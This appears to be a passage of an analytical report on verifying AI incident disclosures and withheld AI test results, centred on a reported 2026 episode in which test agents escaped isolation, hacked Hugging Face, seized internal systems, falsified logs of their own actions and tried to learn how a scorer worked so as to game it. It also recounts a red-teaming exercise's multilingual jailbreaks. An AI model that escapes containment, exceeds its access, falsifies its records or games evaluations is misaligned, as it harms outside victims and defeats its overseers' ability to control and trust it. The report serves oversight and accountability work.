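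The team could do this because the Soviet Union had collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, said publicly in 1992 that the military was responsible, and the researchers could visit the city and interview the victims' families. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes, which indicated that victims had inhaled the bacteria. People outside the military's control still had much of the decisive evidence. The American agencies' accusation against the Soviet Union was correct even though they had a strong motive to make it, so the case also shows the risk of judging a claim by its author's motives.

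The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, before Moscow had announced anything, monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Outsiders could tell from the fallout that there had been an accident, but not why the reactor had exploded. That August, Soviet experts presented their explanation in Vienna, and the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group relied on it for its first report, INSAG-1, which put most of the blame on the operators for breaking the rules.

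In 1992 the same group revised its account in INSAG-7 and gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The control rods, for instance, could briefly raise the power when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down. The group also withdrew some of its charges against the operators. It had written in 1986 that they broke a rule against running the reactor at low power, but no such rule had existed. It still criticized other things they did.

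This correction needed access to Soviet design documents and operating rules. A commission of the Soviet nuclear safety regulator re-examined the accident, and INSAG-7 included the commission's findings. The international experts of 1986 may have been honest and competent, but they had one main source, and publishing their report under an international body's name did not add another.

### Evidence outside the reporter's control

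An AI incident that reaches beyond the developer's computers usually leaves evidence with other people. Each kind of evidence can confirm a different part of the report.

| Evidence | Usual holder | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's logs | The organization attacked | What the attacker reached, took or changed, and when | They stop at the edge of the victim's systems |
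| Network and hosting records | Internet, cloud and hosting companies | Which machines connected, and where data went | They seldom show who or what gave the commands, or why |
| Accounts from other affected companies | Services that the attacker also used or entered | Whether the reporter's list of victims is complete | Each company has a reason to play down its own damage |
| Agent transcripts | The developer | The model's actions and written reasoning | The developer chooses what to share, and an agent may have falsified parts |

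An incident that stays inside the developer's network may leave only the transcripts and the developer's own logs as evidence. Outsiders might never learn that it happened.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another and from the internet, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

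Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous agent system and an attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. The company published it before anyone knew who was responsible, and didn't itself know which model was behind the attack. It had hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police.

OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the attack to OpenAI by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.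 The evidence is strong because the two companies found matching details separately, and because OpenAI had nothing to gain from a false confession.

Later accounts are less independent of one another than they look. OpenAI (2026) says in its running updates that it contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, and skybrian's post in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes that post-mortem at length. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July from recovered agent logs and matched them with its own records, but it cited OpenAI for the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment. The two companies' agreement about the attack on Hugging Face is therefore stronger evidence than their agreement about the escape.

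The accounts differ most on why the agents attacked. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the agents had wanted to obtain the test's solutions. Hugging Face also inferred that they were trying to cheat, in a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). But investigators from the testing organization METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the right answers (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In their view, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

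The distinction matters because stealing an answer key and trying to fool the examiner call for different safeguards. Hugging Face could hardly have settled which it was on its own, because its evidence showed what the agents did, while their reasoning was stored on OpenAI's computers.

A smaller difference concerns who caught the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". In August it explained that the 19 July alert concerned its own systems and had at first shown no connection to Hugging Face. The first statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have concluded from it that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face unaided.

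### What the outside investigators could see

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 that took part in the attack.

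Hugging Face had no way to produce these figures from its side. But Greenblatt (2026) helped conduct the inquiry he summarizes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, so his post doesn't add a second confirmation.

OpenAI decided much of what the investigation could cover. It set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of the company's safeguards and response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the investigators' private report had more than a hundred.

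METR kept one useful protection for readers, who can't see the redacted passages. METR has seen them, and it states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators objected that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, using a simple rule that included any agent that appeared to have used the message board. To test the new set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

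A sample of 100 is barely enough to support a claim like that. Even if the investigators had traced all 100 messages to agents in the set, up to 3% of the 70,000 messages, or 2,100, could still have come from agents outside it, at 95% confidence (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The method also can't find an agent that never wrote on the board.

Other gaps were harder to close:

- *The main model.* An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and the public model GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. OpenAI had shut the research model down, so the investigators couldn't question it or test how it behaved in other situations.
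- *The integrity of the records.* At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained places where an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. The cases that the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. They could not rule out subtler ones.
- *The date of the copy.* OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained control of the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages much, but had no transcripts from those last days.
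- *The reading itself.* Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. It made mistakes, and in one case it played down an agent's plainly deceptive act. It was also one of the two models under investigation.

The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but doubted that they would have noticed. Having an unrelated model reread a random sample of the material would be a partial check that takes little effort. Hugging Face had done its own analysis with GLM-5.2, after the commercial models it tried refused to process the attack data.

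A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while setting very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. In OpenAI's defense, it twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps they had complained about. But it didn't have to, and a less willing company could have stopped after two days and 285 transcripts.

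METR depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report would discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. No government was involved, but OpenAI controlled the questions, access and release, and a political authority can interfere at the same points.

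The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's case for a deeper inquiry. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months, following a narrower inquiry to establish basic facts. The July investigation was of the narrower kind. Like INSAG in 1986, the investigators could describe what happened in some detail, but they would need the developer's design and training records to find causes inside the system.

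OpenAI's own report also leaves out the prompt given to the agents, code from the attack and the messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But according to METR, the agents were instructed to use only one intended flaw for each task and warned that other approaches would fail. This makes it less likely that a careless prompt encouraged the attack, but outsiders can't examine the wording.

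### When did OpenAI know?

OpenAI told the public one day after it connected its agents to Hugging Face. Its report also gives several earlier dates when staff saw something wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | Days before the public statement |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | 56 |
| 27 June | Suspicious scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | 24 |
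| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store | 16 |
| 19 July | Unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | 2 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | 1 |

After the June alert, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the July alert, OpenAI took the software store offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The attack came out of a new set of runs that started almost immediately afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the earlier events as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

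These dates show how much the meaning of a phrase like "disclosed promptly after discovery" depends on which discovery is counted. They don't show that OpenAI concealed the attack on Hugging Face, which happened after the first three dates. A reporting rule should ask for both the date of the first alert and the date on which managers concluded that there had been an incident. Otherwise, an organization under political pressure could delay that conclusion indefinitely and still meet every deadline.

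### Who has to report

Developers are subject to different rules in different places. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025, and the European Union's rules are part of its AI Act. China's measures on cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025 and cover networks in general.

| Place | Who reports | What they report | To whom, and how soon | What the public gets |
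|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death or injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 |
| European Union | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major damage to infrastructure or property | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" | No automatic publication |
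| China | Network operators | Cybersecurity incidents above a set level of severity | Usually the provincial cyberspace office, within four hours; within one hour for critical infrastructure, to its regulator and the police | No automatic publication |

The first two might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, though California also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls. Those cases count only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute each condition. The EU's duty applies to models on the market, and most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

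The Chinese deadlines are the shortest by far. But they depend on the damage to a network, so an official might record a serious break-in without learning that an AI agent was responsible. Hugging Face itself couldn't name the model in its first disclosure.

The US federal incident practices that CAISI and two security agencies issued in October are voluntary. That month, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. According to Stan, the leaders discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, so the warning came without a deadline or a definition of an incident.

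All three sets of rules send the details to a government and give the public little or nothing. A regulator may well catch a company that hides an incident, but if the regulator's superiors want the incident kept quiet, outsiders again have to rely on the victims' logs.

### Reports between rival governments

Washington announced a US–China channel for AI incidents in September 2026. A channel lets one government warn another quickly, which could matter a great deal if an AI agent crosses a border and the victim suspects an attack by a foreign state. But it doesn't give the government receiving the warning a way to check it. In March 1980 the United States asked the Soviet Union through diplomatic channels about the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and within days the Soviet Union replied with the false explanation that contaminated meat had caused it.

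The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted after Chernobyl, requires a country to notify any state the radiation may affect. The country must also supply the time, place and nature of the accident, and other data as they become available. Neighbouring countries can then compare at least some of those figures with their own radiation readings.

The exchange between OpenAI and Hugging Face suggests an equivalent for AI. Each government could send the other a short list of details to look up in its own logs, such as server addresses, account names, times and stolen credentials. A government that doesn't want to reveal a credential could send a cryptographic fingerprint of it instead. Neither would have to open its laboratories. A match would be good evidence that both are looking at the same event. A failure to match would be weaker evidence that they aren't, because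 either side's logs might be incomplete.

This check would work only for incidents with a victim in the other country. If a Chinese or American model broke out of its test environment but never left the developer's network, the other government would have nothing to compare the report with.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Outsiders can sometimes estimate how many incidents have gone unlisted. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist marks some fish, releases them, and later checks what share of a new catch is marked.

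Suppose an official register contains 40 incidents and outside researchers have compiled a separate list of 30. Twelve incidents appear on both. The register therefore caught 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its 40 entries are 40% of the total:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12). The estimated total is 100 (40 × 30 ÷ 12), so about 42 incidents are on neither list. The estimate is rough because only 12 incidents are on both lists. The usual formula for the margin of error gives a range of very roughly 65 to 130 for the total.

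The calculation assumes that an incident's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. This would often be false for real lists of AI incidents. If officials and researchers read the same newspapers, they will find the same famous cases. The overlap might then be 20 instead of 12, and the estimate would fall to 60, which makes the register look much more complete than it is. The estimate can also be too high. If researchers deliberately collect what the register leaves out, the lists might share only six incidents, and the estimate would rise to 200.

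Incidents that neither list could contain are a worse problem. Suppose there were 100 incidents, of which 50 harmed outsiders and 50 stayed inside a developer's network, and both lists could draw only on the 50 that harmed outsiders. With 40 and 30 entries, the lists would share about 24, and the formula would give a total of 50. A reader would conclude that the lists had missed four incidents, when they had missed 54. Neither list could have included the agents' takeover of OpenAI's software store in late June if OpenAI had not described it later.

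The method also requires someone to decide which entries match. The events at OpenAI between May and July could count as one incident or as five. If researchers failed to recognize three of the twelve matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133. Researchers can't match entries without dates, company names and some description of the harm, so they couldn't use a yearly summary without names, like the one California plans, for this.

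## How do withheld findings come out?

Counting methods can suggest how much is missing from the public record, but not what the missing material contains. To learn that, outsiders usually need an insider who talks or an institution with the power to demand documents.

### A leak about NIST's red-teaming exercise

In October 2024, NIST took part in a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. Around 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, testing Meta's Llama language model and products from three smaller companies. They found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarizes a story in *WIRED*. For example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when participants wrote in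 Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. Participants also found some risk categories in NIST's framework too vague to use.

The report was complete, but NIST didn't release it before President Biden left office in January 2025, and no version is known to have been published under the Trump administration either. One participant confirmed in a September 2025 blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report "was never published" and told readers to draw their own conclusions from the date. The post is a first-hand account, but it may not be independent of the *WIRED* story, because its author could have been one of the magazine's unnamed sources.

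Some of the organizers have since described the exercise publicly in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). They write that four companies applied to have their products attacked, and that the attackers came from the 30 best performers in an online round with 457 people. The paper doesn't list any of the 139 methods. It also calls the government partner "undisclosed", although it thanks "our colleagues at NIST" at the end.

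Accounts differ on why the report was withheld. People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If so, Biden-era officials censored themselves before anyone ordered them to. One anonymous participant instead suspected hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. This suspicion has some support. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove that subject and misinformation from the framework used in the exercise, but it also called for more red-teaming of this kind. A third explanation is that the government became more interested in weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under Biden.

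CAISI later published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, about a contest it ran with the security company Gray Swan. The Trump administration therefore doesn't seem to object to red-teaming itself, so it is somewhat more likely that it objected to the subject matter or changed its priorities. None of this is confirmed, since the Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment and nobody has produced a memo or named the official who made the decision. None of these accounts mentions an objection from the companies, though they had an obvious reason to dislike a public list of their weaknesses.

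The leak also came late and contained little that others could use. *WIRED* published its story about ten months after the exercise and gave readers the total, 139, and a few examples. The companies had sent representatives to the event, so they may have fixed their own products, but others building on similar models couldn't tell from the total what to fix.

### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress can ask for withheld findings openly. Three letters from the summer of 2026 bear on AI testing.

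| Letter | Main request | Reply due |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Budd, 26 June | Let CAISI continue its work and publish research where possible | No date |
| Senators Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Coons and Kelly, 3 August | Explain the policy for limiting access to advanced models | Within 30 days |
| Representative Khanna, 13 August | Justify the publication halt, the directors' departures and the deleted testing page; say whether CAISI will test Chinese models for propaganda | 1 September |

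None of the senders could compel an answer by letter, and no public reply to any of the three letters is known. Khanna, as the senior Democrat on a committee with a Republican majority, couldn't issue a subpoena. Budd belonged to the majority party but wrote as an individual senator. His press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), is firmer than his letter, which contains no questions.

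According to MeriTalk, the five Democratic senators sent their letter after the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models and OpenAI decided to limit GPT-5.6 following talks with the administration. They asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. The administration could have answered them fully without mentioning any unpublished CAISI results.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 exactly three weeks after Budd's letter. The letter may have helped, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

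The letters are also weaker evidence of the halt than they look. The letter from Senator Ted Budd's office cites the *Wall Street Journal* story of 9 June. The letter published by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP cites the same story and a Transformer article that repeats it. The story, the article and both letters all rely on the same unnamed sources, so they are not four independent confirmations.

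Letters from legislators sometimes get agencies to disclose information. In August 2025, the Defense Department acknowledged in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency had been involved in a review of the Pentagon's redundancies. But the department could choose whether to answer and what to include.

Democratic committee chairs will gain the power to subpoena documents and call hearings in January 2027, when their party takes control of both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to 173 and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. They plan to examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, but the roundup does not list CAISI's unpublished assessments among the main oversight topics. Some incoming chairs are lobbying against a special AI committee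 to protect their own jurisdictions.

A subpoena has limits too. The administration can claim executive privilege, and a court fight over that claim may outlast the models in question. If a result is classified, a committee may be able to read it, but the public still can't.

### The climate working group

In March 2025 the US Energy Department assembled five scientists who question mainstream climate science. They wrote a report that played down the effects of global warming. The Environmental Protection Agency then cited it in a proposal to repeal the legal finding behind much of US climate regulation.

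The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Wildlife Society says this 1972 law is meant to prevent secret or biased outside influence on federal decisions. When an agency sets up a committee of outside advisers, it must disclose the committee promptly and open its meetings and records. It must also avoid choosing members who all share one point of view, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's complaint (2025).

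The department replied that the scientists had only exchanged facts with an official, which the law allows, and that it had disbanded the group anyway. Judge William Young disagreed and held in September 2025 that the law applied, but he refused to issue a preliminary injunction, partly because the plaintiffs could challenge any later rule based on the report. In January 2026 he ordered the release of nineteen disputed emails in full, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The emails included the names of federal employees who had reviewed the draft, so outsiders could see who in the government had a chance to influence it.

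Young entered judgment on 30 January. Records showed that the group had met in secret at least 18 times, and he wrote that the violations were "now established as a matter of law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). He was satisfied that releasing the records had repaired the harm and dismissed the EPA from the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The plaintiffs got the documents in under six months, which is quick for a lawsuit, but they didn't get the report withdrawn. The Energy Department said it would stay in the public record, as Volcovici reported in *U.S. federal court says Energy Department climate group violated law*.

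This law would apply to only a small part of AI testing. In the passage quoted by the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law*, the judgment depended on whether the group gave "advice and recommendations" or merely exchanged facts. The law would probably cover a panel of outside executives that advised the Commerce Department on which test results to publish. It would not cover CAISI's own testers, because it excludes groups made up entirely of federal employees. The Super Intelligence Force is exempt for the same reason if all its members are officials. The law also lets the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the Force, exempt his office's advisory committees on national security grounds.

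NIST's red-teaming exercise is harder to classify. The participants came from outside government, but a list of ways to break four products looks more like facts than advice. Their comments on how well NIST's framework worked look more like advice.

Anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to request an existing federal record. Agencies may refuse to release classified material, companies' confidential information, and internal drafts and deliberations. An unpublished assessment of a closed model could fall into all three categories. A request for an existing list of completed tests and their dates would be harder to refuse.

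### The Pentagon's missing reports

CAISI has no known legal duty to publish its assessments. By contrast, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, must by law send Congress an annual report in a version that can be released without restrictions. A second law requires the Pentagon to post such reports online, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Congress created the testing office in 1983, after soldiers in Vietnam received M16 rifles that jammed.

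On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports, and readers now need a military access card to use the official collection. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* That worry is reasonable for new reports but a weak reason to hide old ones, which any serious adversary could have copied years ago. The office also left the files themselves on its public website, where POGO could still open them on 17 August.

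POGO believes the removal broke federal law, but no court is known to have ruled on it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to the Pentagon demanding that it restore the reports and answer 26 questions by 26 August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). No public reply is known.

The old duty to publish still helped. The office issued one report a year, so POGO knew exactly which documents to look for and could archive them. POGO was less sure it had every list of the weapons programs the office oversees, because those lists come out irregularly and outsiders can't easily tell whether a set is complete. An AI testing body with a fixed publication schedule would be similarly easy to check, though a report that was never published is much harder to recover than one that officials took down.

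An agency can also obey a publication law while disclosing less. Breaking Defense reported that during the Biden administration, the same office moved many performance details into a restricted version of its annual report, which only defence officials and lawmakers could read. The office dropped the practice after public criticism, according to Responsible Statecraft.

Deep staff cuts can limit what there is to publish. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the Pentagon had cut the testing office from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. A Senate committee had asked for the audit, and Warren's letter quotes the GAO's warning that weapons could now reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Audits like this are another route to disclosure, and auditors can examine an agency's internal workings. But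 in July 2026 the Pentagon blocked the release of another GAO report, on the F-35 fighter, by declaring that it contained controlled information.

### What employees risk

Most leaks begin with an employee, and the law protects company staff and government scientists differently.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected company employees who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, and it doesn't apply to federal scientists.

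The European Union's whistleblower directive covers workers in companies and government. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It can protect someone who goes to the press, for example after an authority has failed to act on a report. But it leaves national secrecy laws in place, and an official who withholds an embarrassing test result doesn't necessarily breach the AI Act.

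US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI company staff and contractors who report dangers or violations to regulators or Congress. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so if this one hasn't passed by early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Federal scientists have older protections under the Whistleblower Protection Act. Since 2012 these have explicitly covered reports that officials censored research, if the employee reasonably believes that the censorship breaks the law, abuses authority or endangers public safety. A NIST scientist who revealed that officials had withheld evidence of a dangerous model would have a good claim to protection, but a weaker one if the withheld work compared two harmless models. In either case, the scientist could speak to the press unless the information was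 classified or a statute barred its release.

Legal protection may not save a whistleblower's job, at least at first. Employees who suffer retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, but President Trump dismissed its head in February 2025. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover NSA staff. They have separate protections for reports to inspectors general and Congress, but not for disclosures to the press. The June 2026 order gave the NSA a leading role in classified AI testing, so fewer of the people who see the results may be able to discuss them publicly.

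In China, insiders face much greater danger if they speak to foreigners. Giving state secrets to a foreign organization normally carries five to ten years in prison, and life in the most serious cases. A revised secrecy law, in force since May 2024, requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. A tester who reported a private company's bad result to a Chinese regulator would probably be much safer than one who sent a state laboratory's result to a foreign newspaper.

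Even a warning to colleagues can bring punishment. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had told other doctors about a new SARS-like illness. They withdrew the reprimand after his death, following a national outcry and an official inquiry. No similar case involving an AI tester is publicly known. But because speaking is so risky, the scarcity of leaks from Chinese laboratories is weak evidence of how much those laboratories withhold.

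### How to read a leak

People who leak findings choose what to release, just as officials do. Suppose an institute has 40 unpublished reports, 36 of them reassuring and four alarming, and an employee gives a reporter the four alarming ones. Even if all four are genuine, a reader who took them as typical would conclude that all the models did badly, when only one in ten did.

The count of 139 methods from the NIST exercise calls for the same caution. The organizers picked skilled attackers and told them to break the systems, so many successes were likely. Readers can't calculate a failure rate without the number of attempts, or tell how many of the methods were serious or nearly identical without the list.

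A source may also know one part of a story much better than another. The participants know what they found, but they were apparently not present when officials decided what to do with the report, so their views on the officials' motive are closer to informed guesses.

Outsiders can test some leaked claims. Meta lets anyone download Llama, so a researcher who knew which version had been tested could check whether its safeguards were weaker in Telugu or Marathi than in English. A positive result would support the leaked finding whatever the leaker's motives, but it would not explain why NIST withheld the report.

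## Do joint tests and international panels escape national politics?

Joint tests and international panels make it harder for one government to shape a finding on its own. They don't escape politics, because governments choose many of the participants. A few American companies also own most of the leading models. They can refuse access, and the US government can pressure them to do so.

### When agreement is strong evidence

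Agreement between two institutions is convincing only if the same pressure, mistake or bad data couldn't have led both to the same answer. In early 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory gave Claude and GPT-5.2 its highest scores for cyberattack skill. That July, UK AISI and CAISI found that the best American models were well ahead of Kimi K3. The institutions used different tests and answer to rival governments, so together their results are good evidence that American models led in hacking at the time.

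Agreement between UK AISI and CAISI is weaker evidence because the two institutes work together and, for closed models, both depend on what the developer gives them. In the earlier worked example, two reassuring reports from honest testers lowered the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to 2%.

Now suppose a developer with a dangerous model has a 10% chance of giving every institute a more cautious copy, which passes as often as a safe model would. After two reassuring reports, there is then a 6% chance that the model is dangerous, and after five, 4%. Every institute would be testing the same misleading copy, so a hundred more reports would hardly change that figure, and one test of the version the public uses could be more informative than all of them.

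### UK AISI's place in government

UK AISI is the most active public evaluator of American models, so its independence matters beyond Britain. According to its website, it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But by September 2026 the AI minister belonged to the Cabinet Office and a differently named department, according to the address on a committee chairman's letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026). It isn't clear whether the institute has moved too.

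Ministers can redirect the work of the UK's AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would work more closely with the defence ministry's scientists and the national security agencies, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

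Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", which could be true if it had been doing little on bias and free speech. The institute still seems to cover the danger of losing control of AI, since Kyle told members of Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. But a minister had publicly ruled out some subjects as a focus, much as the Trump administration later did with CAISI.

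The same announcement included a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The department was therefore seeking business from a company whose models its institute tests. This is a conflict of interest, although there is no sign that it changed a result.

One close tie between the institute and the prime minister has since weakened. Jade Leung gave up her full-time jobs as his AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer at the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and an adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

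Parliament has had trouble questioning the institute. In July 2026, Byrne's committee asked for a meeting and waited almost two months for an answer. The institute then proposed a date when members would be away at party conferences. This may have been poor administration rather than avoidance, but a body that ministers can redirect needs scrutiny from people outside the government.

Money is less of a problem for UK AISI, though published figures for its budget look inconsistent. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express, reports that the British government has backed the institute with £360 million (about $480 million), while CAISI was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure appears to cover several years, so the resulting ratio of 48 to 1 would overstate the annual gap. Transformer compares single years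 and gives a ratio of almost six to one. It uses $15 million for CAISI, including a loan, which implies a little under $90 million for UK AISI.

### Access by permission

UK AISI can't require companies to share their models. CEPA, a think tank, reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share models with the institute before release under voluntary agreements. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

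In April 2026, goodwill was enough for UK AISI to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 16 June, when the House of Lords discussed the US decision to cut off foreign access to Mythos and Fable, a minister could at least say that the institute had already tested both.

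In September, however, the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to the next version, Mythos 5.1. Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

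According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, the stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. That is a reasonable aim when models have been breaking into real computer systems. But the request also means the US government could delay a foreign check on American models until it had finished its own, possibly secret review.

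Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic did not explain why it withheld the earlier model. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is refusing for its own reasons or complying with a government request.

Access returned after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

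Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. That is an advantage, but the September episode showed how much the institute's position depends on one of those superpowers.

### What UK AISI publishes

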